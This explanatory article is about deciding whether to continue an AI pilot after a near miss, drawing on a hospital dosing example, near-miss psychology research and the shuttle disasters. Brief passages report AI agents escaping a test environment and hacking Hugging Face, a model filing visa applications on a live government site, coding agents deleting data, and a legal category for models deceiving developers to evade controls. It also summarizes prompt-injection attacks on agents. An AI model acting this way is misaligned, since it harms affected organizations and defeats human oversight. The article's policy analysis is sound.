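# How organizations decide whether to continue an AI pilot after a near miss

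## What counts as a near miss in an AI pilot

Organizations often run a pilot, a limited and monitored trial of an AI system, before deciding whether to use it more widely. Some pilots produce a serious error that hurts nobody, and someone then has to decide whether to continue. That decision is harder than it looks because people can focus either on the harm the error could have caused or on the fact that it caused none.

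Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that drafts the list of medicines each patient takes home, and tries it on two wards for three months before deciding whether to use it everywhere. A doctor reads and signs every draft. Separately, a pharmacist reviews one in twenty signed lists, picked at random, to collect figures for the final evaluation. In the fifth week, the tool writes "daily" next to methotrexate, a drug that arthritis patients take once a week and that can kill when taken every day. The doctor signs the list. By chance, the list is in the pharmacist's sample, the pharmacist reads it that afternoon instead of at the end of the month, and the patient is still on the ward because their lift home is late. The pharmacist corrects the list, and the patient goes home unharmed.

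The wrong list was a near miss, an event that could well have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard caught it. If the patient had taken the pills and fallen ill, it would have been an incident. The tool's tendency to confuse weekly and daily doses is a hazard, and it existed before the fifth week. The safeguard was the check the hospital had planned, the doctor's signature. If the hospital now switches the tool off while it investigates, that is a suspension, a halt to some or all use with the possibility of restarting. A restart condition is what the hospital requires before switching the tool on again, such as correct doses in 500 old cases. A careful hospital would also have written down a stopping rule before the pilot began, meaning a threshold that triggers suspension or an end to the pilot, such as "one signed list with a potentially fatal dose".

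### Where the definitions disagree

People who study AI failures do not all use the terms "incident", "hazard" and "near miss" in the same way. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew up definitions for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. They define an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and they explicitly include near misses in this category.

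*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classifies near misses as incidents. It defines a hazard as a condition of the system itself. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world, and a situation can produce an incident, which is either a near miss or a harm event. The hospital's tool had the hazard when it arrived, the situation began on the first day of the pilot, and the signed list was the near miss.

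*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that policy definitions mostly require realized harm, while broader ones also include harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts a "near harm event". AIAAIC, another public repository, also accepts potential harm, but only from events that become public. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. The methotrexate list is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition, an incident under Wei and Heim's, and not a serious incident under the AI Act. AIAAIC would count it only if it became public.

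A hospital whose policy requires a review after every "incident" will review the methotrexate list under one definition of the word but only file it under another. The simplest approach is to use "incident" for events that caused harm, "near miss" for events that could well have caused serious harm but didn't, and "hazard" for the underlying condition.

Even then, the line between a near miss and an incident is blurry, because the OECD defines harm broadly. Its definition includes psychological harm and counts an organization's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. If a false alert from an AI system leads police to stop and search someone, the person's fright and the possible violation of their rights could make the event an incident, even if nobody is injured. The same event is also a near miss for something much worse. Sidhu and colleagues list this distinction as an open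 problem, along with whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. Counting matters for any stopping rule based on the number of near misses, because if the tool makes the same dosing mistake on three lists, the hospital could record one near miss or three.

### Luck and safeguards

A near miss can end well because a planned check worked or because of luck, and the two call for different decisions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the tool drafts 2,000 lists a month during the pilot and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, making two dangerous lists a month. If doctors catch nine in ten of these, they miss one about every five months. If they catch only half, they miss one every month. If the hospital then used the tool everywhere, with ten times as many lists, doctors would miss two dangerous lists a month in the first case and ten in the second.

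When a doctor catches a dangerous medication list from the AI tool, the hospital gets favorable evidence about how the tool and doctor work together, which is what it is testing. It may reasonably continue the pilot if such errors are no more frequent than it expected and doctors will check just as well when their workload grows. If the doctor signs the list and the patient escapes harm only because their lift home was late, the hospital's planned protection has failed, and the lucky outcome is no evidence that the next patient will be safe. The hospital should then decide much as it would have if the patient had taken the pills, although experiments suggest that people tend to do the opposite.

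The pharmacist's sample also suggests how many dangerous lists may have been missed. A reviewer who reads one list in twenty will, over the long run, miss about nineteen dangerous lists for every one found. A single catch is therefore a good reason to check the remaining signed lists, though it does not prove that nineteen other patients went home with wrong instructions.

Deciding whether luck or a safeguard prevented harm takes care, since a check may exist on paper and do little. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that human review can be nominal if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree. They also describe "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. A doctor who has signed 400 correct lists will probably read the next one faster. Their paper is a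 perspective piece with no new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means a safeguard can weaken during a pilot even if the software doesn't change. A catch can also look like the safeguard working when it was closer to luck. If the doctor had spotted the methotrexate error only through knowing the patient, the hospital could not count on a similar error being caught for a patient the doctor didn't know.

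### The choices

After a near miss an organization has roughly five options.

| Decision | What the hospital would do | What would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue unchanged | Correct the list, log the error and carry on | A planned check stopped the error, and such errors are no more common than expected |
| Continue with a fix | Have the vendor block daily methotrexate | The hospital knows the cause, and a test shows that the fix works |
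| Restrict the scope or add human review | Keep the tool away from high-risk drugs, or have a pharmacist read every list | The danger sits in one part of the work, or the extra reviewers have time to read properly |
| Suspend | Switch the tool off on one or both wards and set a restart condition | The planned check failed, and nobody yet knows how often |
| End | Go back for good to lists that doctors write | No achievable error rate is acceptable, or the necessary checks cost more than the tool saves |

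In this example, suspending the pilot looks right, at least until someone has read the other signed lists. The hospital might then restart with a pharmacist reading every list that contains a high-risk drug. A fix alone deserves some suspicion, because it is easy to repair only the case everybody has just seen. Blocking daily methotrexate would not prevent the same error with alendronate, an osteoporosis tablet that many patients also take once a week.

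A law or a contract may require the organization to suspend the pilot. If a hospital puts off the decision and nobody switches the tool off on the day of the near miss, it has in effect chosen to continue the pilot unchanged, without anyone taking responsibility for that choice.

### Who decides, and what they can see

The project team usually knows the most about the event, because it has the drafts and logs and can ask the doctor what happened. But it also planned the pilot and would generally like it to succeed. An executive can weigh the pilot against its cost and cancel the contract, but may know only what the team puts in a summary. A safety officer, who looks after risk across the whole organization, can compare the event with the mistakes doctors made before the tool was introduced. This comparison is easy to forget, but it is important because doctors also make mistakes without the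 tool. Whether the safety officer can stop a pilot varies between organizations.

The vendor knows what changed in the last update and may know whether other customers have had the same problem. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers of AI systems run automated filters over what goes into and comes out of their models, but a wrong dose in a well-formatted list may not trigger any filter, and the vendor cannot see what the patient took. Automated detection misses many incidents even in generative AI cloud services, where people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents in one analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The vendor can offer a vendor assurance, a statement that its product is safe, worked as designed or has been fixed. The customer often has no independent way to check this statement, and the vendor has an interest in keeping the sale.

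A regulator can compare many organizations and sometimes has the power to stop them, but it depends heavily on what others report. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll about consumer products in general, in which people who had a problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. If AI systems follow the same pattern, the organization running the pilot will hear of trouble well before the vendor or the regulator does. This is a reason to decide before the pilot who may stop it and what the other parties must tell that person.

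### Why so few near misses are on record

Near misses are probably far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Nobody knows whether AI errors follow similar proportions, because nobody collects them systematically. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

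Existing collections of AI incidents depend on publicity. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the monitor finds its cases in news reports and acknowledges that these are likely only a subset of what happens. Errors that are corrected quietly, such as when a pharmacist fixes a list, don't make the news and so are left out.

Aviation shows that people will report their own close calls under the right conditions. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received over two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the fact that NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it and removes names from the reports, and that the aviation regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The same design did poorly on the railroads, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that competing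 AI developers would be more willing to join.

Legal reporting duties cover few near misses, because most apply only after actual harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of event from the law, three of which involve harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect at the start of 2027, set a 72-hour deadline and use essentially the same definition. These laws bind developers, not the hospitals, schools or cities that use their products. In Europe, the European Commission's *Commission issues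 draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes a duty on providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities, but only of serious incidents.

A 2026 incident tested these thresholds when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded that no such breakout had clearly met the state laws' definition. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

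Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site. The department processed none of them. A White House task force has since said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and federal agencies have published voluntary incident practices.

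Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a reporting system has to specify which events count, what information to give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends making near misses reportable, including those that happen in training, testing and internal use. This would probably increase the number of reports, and Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can overwhelm the people who read them.

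The near misses on record so far are a skewed sample, because they are the ones that a journalist, an injured party or a candid company made public. They can show how particular decisions went, but not how often organizations suspend a pilot after a close call. Some of the best-documented decisions did not strictly concern pilots. Waymo's driverless cars in Austin and the coding agents that deleted companies' data were commercial products, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were in tests or internal use. Some of these events also did real harm. They are still informative because the people in charge faced the same five options and had a similarly incomplete picture of what had gone wrong, though the pressures on them differed. A company with paying customers loses revenue for every day of a suspension, whereas a hospital trying out a tool on two wards can usually go back to how it worked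 a month earlier.

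## Why people carry on after a close call

People may keep a system running after a near miss to avoid losing revenue, but they also carry on when they have almost nothing to lose by stopping. Researchers have reproduced this in experiments with students, NASA staff and pilots. Hardly any of these studies involve AI, but the participants were in much the same position as someone deciding whether to continue an AI pilot. They knew that an error could have been serious and that the outcome had been fine.

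### The lucky manager

The best-known experiments come from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study management at Georgetown University. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure, so an error that a planned check stopped would not count. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager called Chris. According to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article they wrote with Peter Madsen, participants read that Chris was supervising the launch of an unmanned spacecraft and, short of time, skipped both a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the craft launched and sent back data without trouble. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but that the craft could still send data because the sun happened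 to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and NASA lost the craft.

Chris made the same decisions each time, but participants rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the untroubled mission, and significantly lower after the loss. Psychologists call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Unlike participants who read about the untroubled mission, those who read about the lucky escape knew that the flaw was real and that Chris had missed it, but this made little difference to their ratings.

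A second set of experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95% likely, and that driving through one had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley also told one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. According to the *Harvard Business Review* article, three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

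Someone who has seen a rover survive several storms might reasonably conclude that the true chance of wheel failure is below 40%, and so have a legitimate reason to drive. Statisticians call revising a probability in light of evidence Bayesian updating. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people were not necessarily lowering the probability. People still knew the figure was 40%, but they were more comfortable with it. The researchers therefore separate calculated risk, which people reach by following rules, from felt risk, the sense of danger a situation gives them. They suggest that felt risk comes from association, so a storm that reminds people of earlier storms that ended well feels safer, regardless of the calculated probability.

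At the hospital in the earlier example, the people who read the risk register might have stopped worrying about a dangerous dose by week twelve, even though the register still lists it as "possible, severe", as it did in week one.

In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) offers a slightly different explanation, base-rate neglect, which means that people give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them and too little to how often such cases go wrong. Kirshner's four studies start from the idea that thinking in concrete detail makes this worse. If that's right, a team that spends its whole review meeting on the one methotrexate list may misjudge how often the tool gets doses wrong.

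Most of these studies ask people what they would do in an imagined situation, and a simulated rover can't hurt anyone. The effect also appears outside space missions and among people who aren't students. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who read about earlier storms that had spared a home were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of the general public and of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters, who might be expected to judge the risk better.

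### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

Some near misses do frighten people. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin proposed that the reaction depends on how people interpret the event. People who see a disaster that did not happen take it as a sign that the system is resilient, so they underestimate the danger next time and make riskier choices. Seeing a disaster that almost happened removes this false reassurance and makes people more willing to take precautions. The researchers found this pattern with three hazards (evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water) and among people with different levels of expertise.

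Some researchers call near misses that reassure people "resilient" and those that alarm them "vulnerable". These labels describe how people interpret an event, and the same event can often be interpreted either way. An essay on PreventionWeb, the United Nations' website on disaster risk, describes a house that survives a mudslide because of a random pattern of trees. The owner could conclude that the house is in a safe spot or that it was nearly destroyed.

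The wording of an incident log can therefore affect whether a pilot continues. The methotrexate list could accurately be logged as "Wrong dose found by pharmacist, corrected before discharge, no harm" or as "Doctor signed a potentially fatal dose; patient would have taken it home if their lift had been on time." An executive who reads only the first version will probably keep the pilot going. Dillon-Merrill (2020), in *How near misses*, argues that people with different near-miss experiences will judge the same facts and the same calculated risk differently, so the facts may not be enough to make them act.

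Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, points out that in this research people told of a vulnerable near miss were only about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss. The alarming account cancelled the reassurance but added no caution. On that reading, a safety officer who presents a frightening near miss to the board may only restore the caution the board had before the pilot started.

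### Pilots and their superiors

Aviation is a good place to check these findings because pilots train for emergencies and many have had close calls. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey. They gave 142 pilots stories about a pilot who takes off in doubtful weather and isn't qualified to fly by instruments alone. The stories began identically, but the pilot either landed without incident, flew into cloud and managed to turn around, or flew into cloud and crashed. Participants thought the pilot who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than the pilot who landed without incident. They rated the pilot who escaped from the cloud much like the one who never entered it.

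Walmsley and Gilbey then asked 62 other pilots to predict how three planned flights would end. Ten days later, the researchers told the pilots the outcomes and asked them to recall their predictions. For flights that had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember giving that outcome a higher probability than they had. This hindsight bias could easily affect the evaluation of an AI pilot project. After three months without harm, managers may sincerely remember expecting no trouble, unless somebody wrote down their estimates at the start. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so the results may not apply to airline captains.

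In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2000), Michael Morris and Paul Moore predicted that people learn most from a close call when they think "if I had done this differently, it would have been less dangerous", and that people who have to answer to superiors think this way less often. Reports that experienced pilots had filed after real incidents supported both predictions, as did experiments in which students flew a simulator under different kinds of accountability. A pilot who expects a manager to judge the flight has a reason to dwell on the bad weather rather than on their own actions.

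This is hard to reconcile with Dillon and Tinsley's view that failing to hold managers accountable for near misses is a missed chance to learn. Chris has no reason to change if nobody calls Chris to account, but expecting a reprimand may keep Chris from thinking honestly about what went wrong or from telling anyone about it. It is probably best to hold people accountable for reporting and analyzing a near miss, not for having had one. NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation works roughly on that principle.

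Leaders can also make near misses easier to see. Design World, an engineering magazine, describes a study Madsen worked on that used NASA's anomaly records from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognized more events as near misses in periods when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Madsen said employees are good at noticing what managers actually value, so talking about safety has little effect unless managers also act on it. It is hard to be sure of cause and effect from such records, since a worrying run of anomalies might itself prompt leaders to talk about safety.

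### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

A near miss can mislead a review meeting, and a long series of them can change what an organization regards as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed. Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

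The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage either ring. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the joint's design was faulty, and that NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

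In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan showed that NASA went through much the same sequence again and again:

1. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as a damaged ring.
2. NASA officially acknowledged that the risk had gone up.
3. Engineers examined the evidence and ran tests.
4. NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

When the shuttle came back safely, the flight became part of the evidence for the next review.

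Engineers first found damage after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when hot gas had eaten into a primary ring. They identified a probable cause and tested rings they had deliberately damaged more deeply. Those rings still sealed, so the engineers concluded that there was a safety margin. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as a part with no dependable backup, whose failure would destroy the shuttle, and then issued a waiver so flights could continue. Erosion returned on several flights in 1984. It was within the margin from the tests, and engineers began to describe it as acceptable. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot showing that gas had blown past a primary ring. In April a primary ring in another joint failed completely and the gas damaged the backup. NASA responded with a formal launch constraint, but the manager responsible waived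 it for every later flight.

At first, the standard was that gas should not damage the rings. By 1985, it was effectively that the second ring should hold. No one at NASA would have agreed to that change in 1981, but no one had to, because reviewers always compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted.

Vaughan's account is unsettling because it doesn't depend on anyone cutting corners. The engineers ran tests, wrote reports and held the required reviews. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to their reasoning. He wrote that erosion was "a clue that something was wrong", since the rings were not supposed to erode. It made no sense to him to claim a safety factor of three because a ring had burned only a third of the way through, when nobody fully understood why it had burned.

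NASA reformed its safety organization after Challenger but then did something similar with foam. The shuttle's external fuel tank shed pieces of insulating foam, although the design requirements did not allow debris to strike the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that tanks may have lost foam on every mission. Foam came off the left bipod ramp on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. In October 2002 a piece from that area dented one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Three months later foam from the same place broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its way home, killing seven more astronauts. Vaughan recounts that at a press conference a few days later, the program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and discounted it as the probable cause.

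NASA's repetition of the pattern fits research by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler. They found that organizations go through cycles of learning and forgetting, and typically learn just after a serious accident, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). This is a problem for anyone running a pilot, because a pilot ideally has no serious accident to learn from.

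Everyday problems are usually less dramatic than a burned O-ring. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, a 2024 paper on health care, lists inadequate staffing, failing equipment and skipped safety procedures among the problems that staff may report at first but later treat as normal if no patient suffers. The *Self evaluation tool*, a checklist from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers based on the Columbia accident, warns that each deliberate violation without consequences makes the next one easier to approve. On a busy Friday, a doctor in the hospital's pilot might sign a list without opening the patient's notes. If nothing goes wrong, the ward may do the same every Friday, and its managers may eventually count on the time saved when they plan staffing.

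### Rehberger on AI agents

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He was mainly concerned with agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or sending messages, and with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read. Willison (2025), in a post of the same name, quotes the essay's central argument, which is that language models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when somebody is trying to mislead them. Rehberger argues that companies still let the models' output trigger consequential actions, usually without trouble. Over time they relax their guard or skip human review because "it worked last time", and they take the absence of a successful attack as proof of good security.

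The near-miss effect can also apply to an entire industry. In December 2025, Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection as long as no headline-grabbing attack had done real economic harm.

Rehberger's comparison with NASA works well for attacks. Unlike O-rings, attackers learn, and they have more reason to try once a system handles something valuable. If nobody tried to attack a system this year, the lack of successful attacks is little evidence that it will be safe next year. The comparison is weaker for organizations that have no written standard. NASA had a written requirement, and Vaughan could show how it gave way flight by flight. Many organizations that use AI agents never wrote down what the agent must not do or how often a person should check it. Without a documented standard, drift is harder to notice and to prove. Rehberger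 argues that organizations tend to drift, but doesn't measure how many companies have actually reduced their checks.

### When a harmless record is evidence

Experience without harm is some evidence that a system is safe. People know airliners are safe partly because airliners have completed an enormous number of flights safely. An organization that treated every harmless month as a warning could never learn that a system works.

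According to Sandman, near misses can reasonably reassure people who don't know how often they lead to accidents. Suppose a company knows from long experience that a certain kind of mistake leads to one accident for every 50 near misses. Each near miss is then a warning, and if near misses go up, accidents probably will too. But if nobody knows the rate, and a tank has seemed close to exploding hundreds of times but never has, it is rational to suspect that it was never that close. Sandman thinks safety professionals tend to reason in the first way and everybody else in the second, though he says he has not found a study that tests this. If he is right, that would explain why a safety officer's warning can reassure the people who hear it.

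A harmless near miss therefore shows that the dangerous error happens, perhaps more often than anyone expected, but it also gives a little evidence that the error doesn't always lead to harm. With methotrexate, doctors learn almost nothing from the harmless outcome, because they already know what daily doses can do to a patient. The new information is that the tool made the error and the doctor signed it. When an error's consequences are unknown, as with a badly worded summary of a patient's history, a few hundred harmless cases could be informative.

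A list of disasters that began with ignored warnings can't show what share of ignored warnings end in disaster. Tinsley, in a 2023 restatement of the research, says that many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near misses. But Sandman warns that investigators look for earlier near misses after an accident and nearly always find some, while few people catalog the near misses that led to nothing. To know whether near misses predicted a particular tank's explosion, one would have to know whether it had more of them than tanks that didn't explode, and the same goes for AI pilots.

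The O-ring history suggests one way to tell evidence from drift: ask whether the earlier harmless uses took place in the same conditions as the next one will. Investigators later found that only four of the 21 shuttle launches at 61°F or warmer showed heat damage to the O-rings, while every colder launch did. The warm flights were therefore nearly irrelevant to a launch in freezing weather. Similarly, three months without incident on two wards are weak evidence that a model will be safe in an intensive care unit, or on the same two wards after the vendor has updated it.

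It also matters whether anyone understands why there was no harm. If the hospital plants 100 wrong doses among the drafts and doctors catch 97 of them, it has an explanation for its clean record and can check in six months whether that explanation still holds. NASA had calculated a margin for the O-rings but did not fully understand what caused the erosion, so it could not tell when the margin would run out.

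It also matters whether the organization set its standard before or after the near miss. If a hospital decided before the pilot that it could accept two minor dosing errors per thousand lists, and then found two, it has learned that the tool performs as expected. If it planned for none, found two, and only then decided that two was acceptable, it is doing what NASA did. Changing a standard can be right, for example when the original was plainly too strict, but somebody should then have to defend the new standard as if the pilot were starting that day.

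Finally, a clean record means little if nobody would have noticed any harm. A patient who takes methotrexate every day at home may fall ill two weeks later and go to a different hospital, where the doctors have no reason to suspect a drafting tool. Even when every condition is met, a pilot usually cannot supply nearly enough harmless uses to rule out a rare disaster.

### Money already spent

Some people carry on after a close call because they don't see anything wrong. Others may see a problem but carry on because they have already put money, time or reputation into the project. Economists call spending that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and in standard theory it shouldn't affect what to do next.

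Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) that people are more likely to continue a project if they have already spent money on it. They asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that has spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar can't detect. A competitor then starts selling a plane that radar can't detect either, and that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) would spend the last million on finishing the inferior plane. When the company had spent nothing yet and was considering whether to put $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 people (17%) said yes. Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which a university theater gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of its $15 season tickets. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about four plays on average,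 and people with discounts went to slightly more than three.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already committed to it. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division would get $10 million, while others were told that an earlier executive had chosen. All of them learned how that division had performed and then divided a further $20 million. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9 million. Bad news led the people responsible for the original decision to spend more, apparently because they wanted to prove it right.

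The size of the sunk-cost effect varies between studies. Jijie Wang and Mark Keil combined 20 sunk-cost experiments in a 2007 meta-analysis and found a large effect, which was stronger when the scenario was an information technology project. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) built a computer game in which players could lose real money by chasing sunk costs, and found only small and inconsistent effects. People may be more careful with their own money than with an imaginary company's. A manager in charge of an AI pilot is spending an employer's money and has a reputation to protect, so the scenarios about an imaginary company are the closer comparison.

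Keil spent much of his career studying escalation, in which organizations continue failing software projects. He, Joan Mann and Arun Rai surveyed information-systems auditors and estimated in 2000 that 30% to 40% of software projects involve some escalation. In a 1995 case study, Keil described an expert system, a type of AI built from hand-written rules, that was meant to help a computer company's sales staff prepare correct orders. The company kept paying for it for more than a decade, although the sales staff made little use of it.

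In the first version of Arkes and Blumer's radar plane scenario, the company has spent a lot, but the project is also 90% finished, so people may choose to continue because they like to finish things rather than because of the money already spent. Keil, Mann and Rai found that this pull toward completion explained escalation in software projects better than several rival theories, including self-justification. It could be a particular problem for pilots because they have an end date. After a near miss in week eleven of twelve, it is tempting to leave the problem to the final evaluation, even though the patients in week twelve face the same risk as those in week three.

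Staw's experiment suggests that the team that proposed the pilot should not decide alone whether to continue. Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognize and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. Replacing the project leader after every near miss would be unreasonable, but an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) supports a milder measure. People invested less in a losing product when they knew that others would judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out.

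### Bad news that does not arrive

All of this assumes that the person who decides has heard about the near miss. In a teleconference on the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching because the cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. The company's executives and project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center rejected their calls for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center. The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about the rings' recent history, Thiokol's initial written advice not to launch below 53°F, or the engineers' continuing opposition after their managers reversed that advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. It also found that no safety representative was at the teleconference, because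 nobody had thought to invite one.

Vaughan puts less weight on withheld information. In her account, many of the people who knew about the O-rings had come to regard the damage as acceptable, so more reports might not have changed the decision. Both explanations can be partly right. The engineers' objections that evening were new information and did not reach top management. But for several years before that, the reports sent up the chain had described the erosion as a risk NASA could accept. An organization running a pilot therefore needs more than a rule that staff report near misses upward. The reports also need to include the original standard, so that readers who weren't at the earlier meetings can see how far the organization has moved from it.

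Most withheld news is much more ordinary than this. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of health workers, found that when they could solve a safety problem on the spot, they nearly always did so and moved on without reporting it. This helps the patient and saves time that day, but the organization learns nothing and the problem comes back. The study cites earlier research in which staff lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to coping with failures that someone could have fixed. In *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, nurses described near misses as part of the daily routine. One with 12 years of experience had come to think of habitual slips as nothing big, and so saw no need to report them. Both studies are based on interviews, which show how people justify not reporting better than they show how often it happens.

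A drafting tool could make this worse, because correcting a wrong dose in a draft takes a doctor five seconds and feels like editing. Few people would think of it as a near miss, so the pilot's evaluation would show few errors and satisfied users.

Project managers also filter the news they report. Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace (2007) asked software project managers about the status reports they wrote and found that 60% of the reports were biased. The bias was twice as likely to make the project look better as to make it look worse. Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect".

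Keil and his colleagues also describe a "deaf effect", in which a manager hears bad news and carries on anyway. In an experiment by Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson (2006), participants were more likely to listen to a credible messenger. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur (2016) found that managers take an auditor's warning more seriously if they see the auditor as a partner rather than an opponent. A safety officer whom the project team first meets on the day of the near miss is at a disadvantage.

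### Good reasons to carry on

Some researchers think the literature on escalation is too critical of people who persist. Michael Bowen argued in 1987 that participants in many of the experiments get ambiguous feedback, so continuing is a reasonable response to a dilemma and looks like an error only because the experimenter has labeled the project a failure. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon (2010) add that past spending can be informative. A project that has used up most of its expected cost may be nearly finished, and the remaining cost may be small compared with the return. They also point out that a reputation for finishing things can be valuable.

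Using made-up numbers, suppose the hospital has spent $400,000 on the pilot. That money is gone whether or not the pilot continues, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Finishing the pilot would cost $50,000, and having a pharmacist read every list with a high-risk drug would cost another $30,000. The hospital thinks there is an even chance that the finished pilot will lead to wider use worth $300,000. The expected gain is $150,000 for a cost of $80,000, so on financial grounds it should finish. If the near miss has reduced the chance of wider use to one in five, the expected gain is only $60,000 and it should stop.

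The case for continuing is weaker when patients are at risk. Someone who escalates in Staw's experiment wastes the company's money, but when a hospital carries on with an unsafe tool, patients bear most of the risk, usually without being asked. A cheap fix therefore justifies continuing only if it also passes a test on similar errors.

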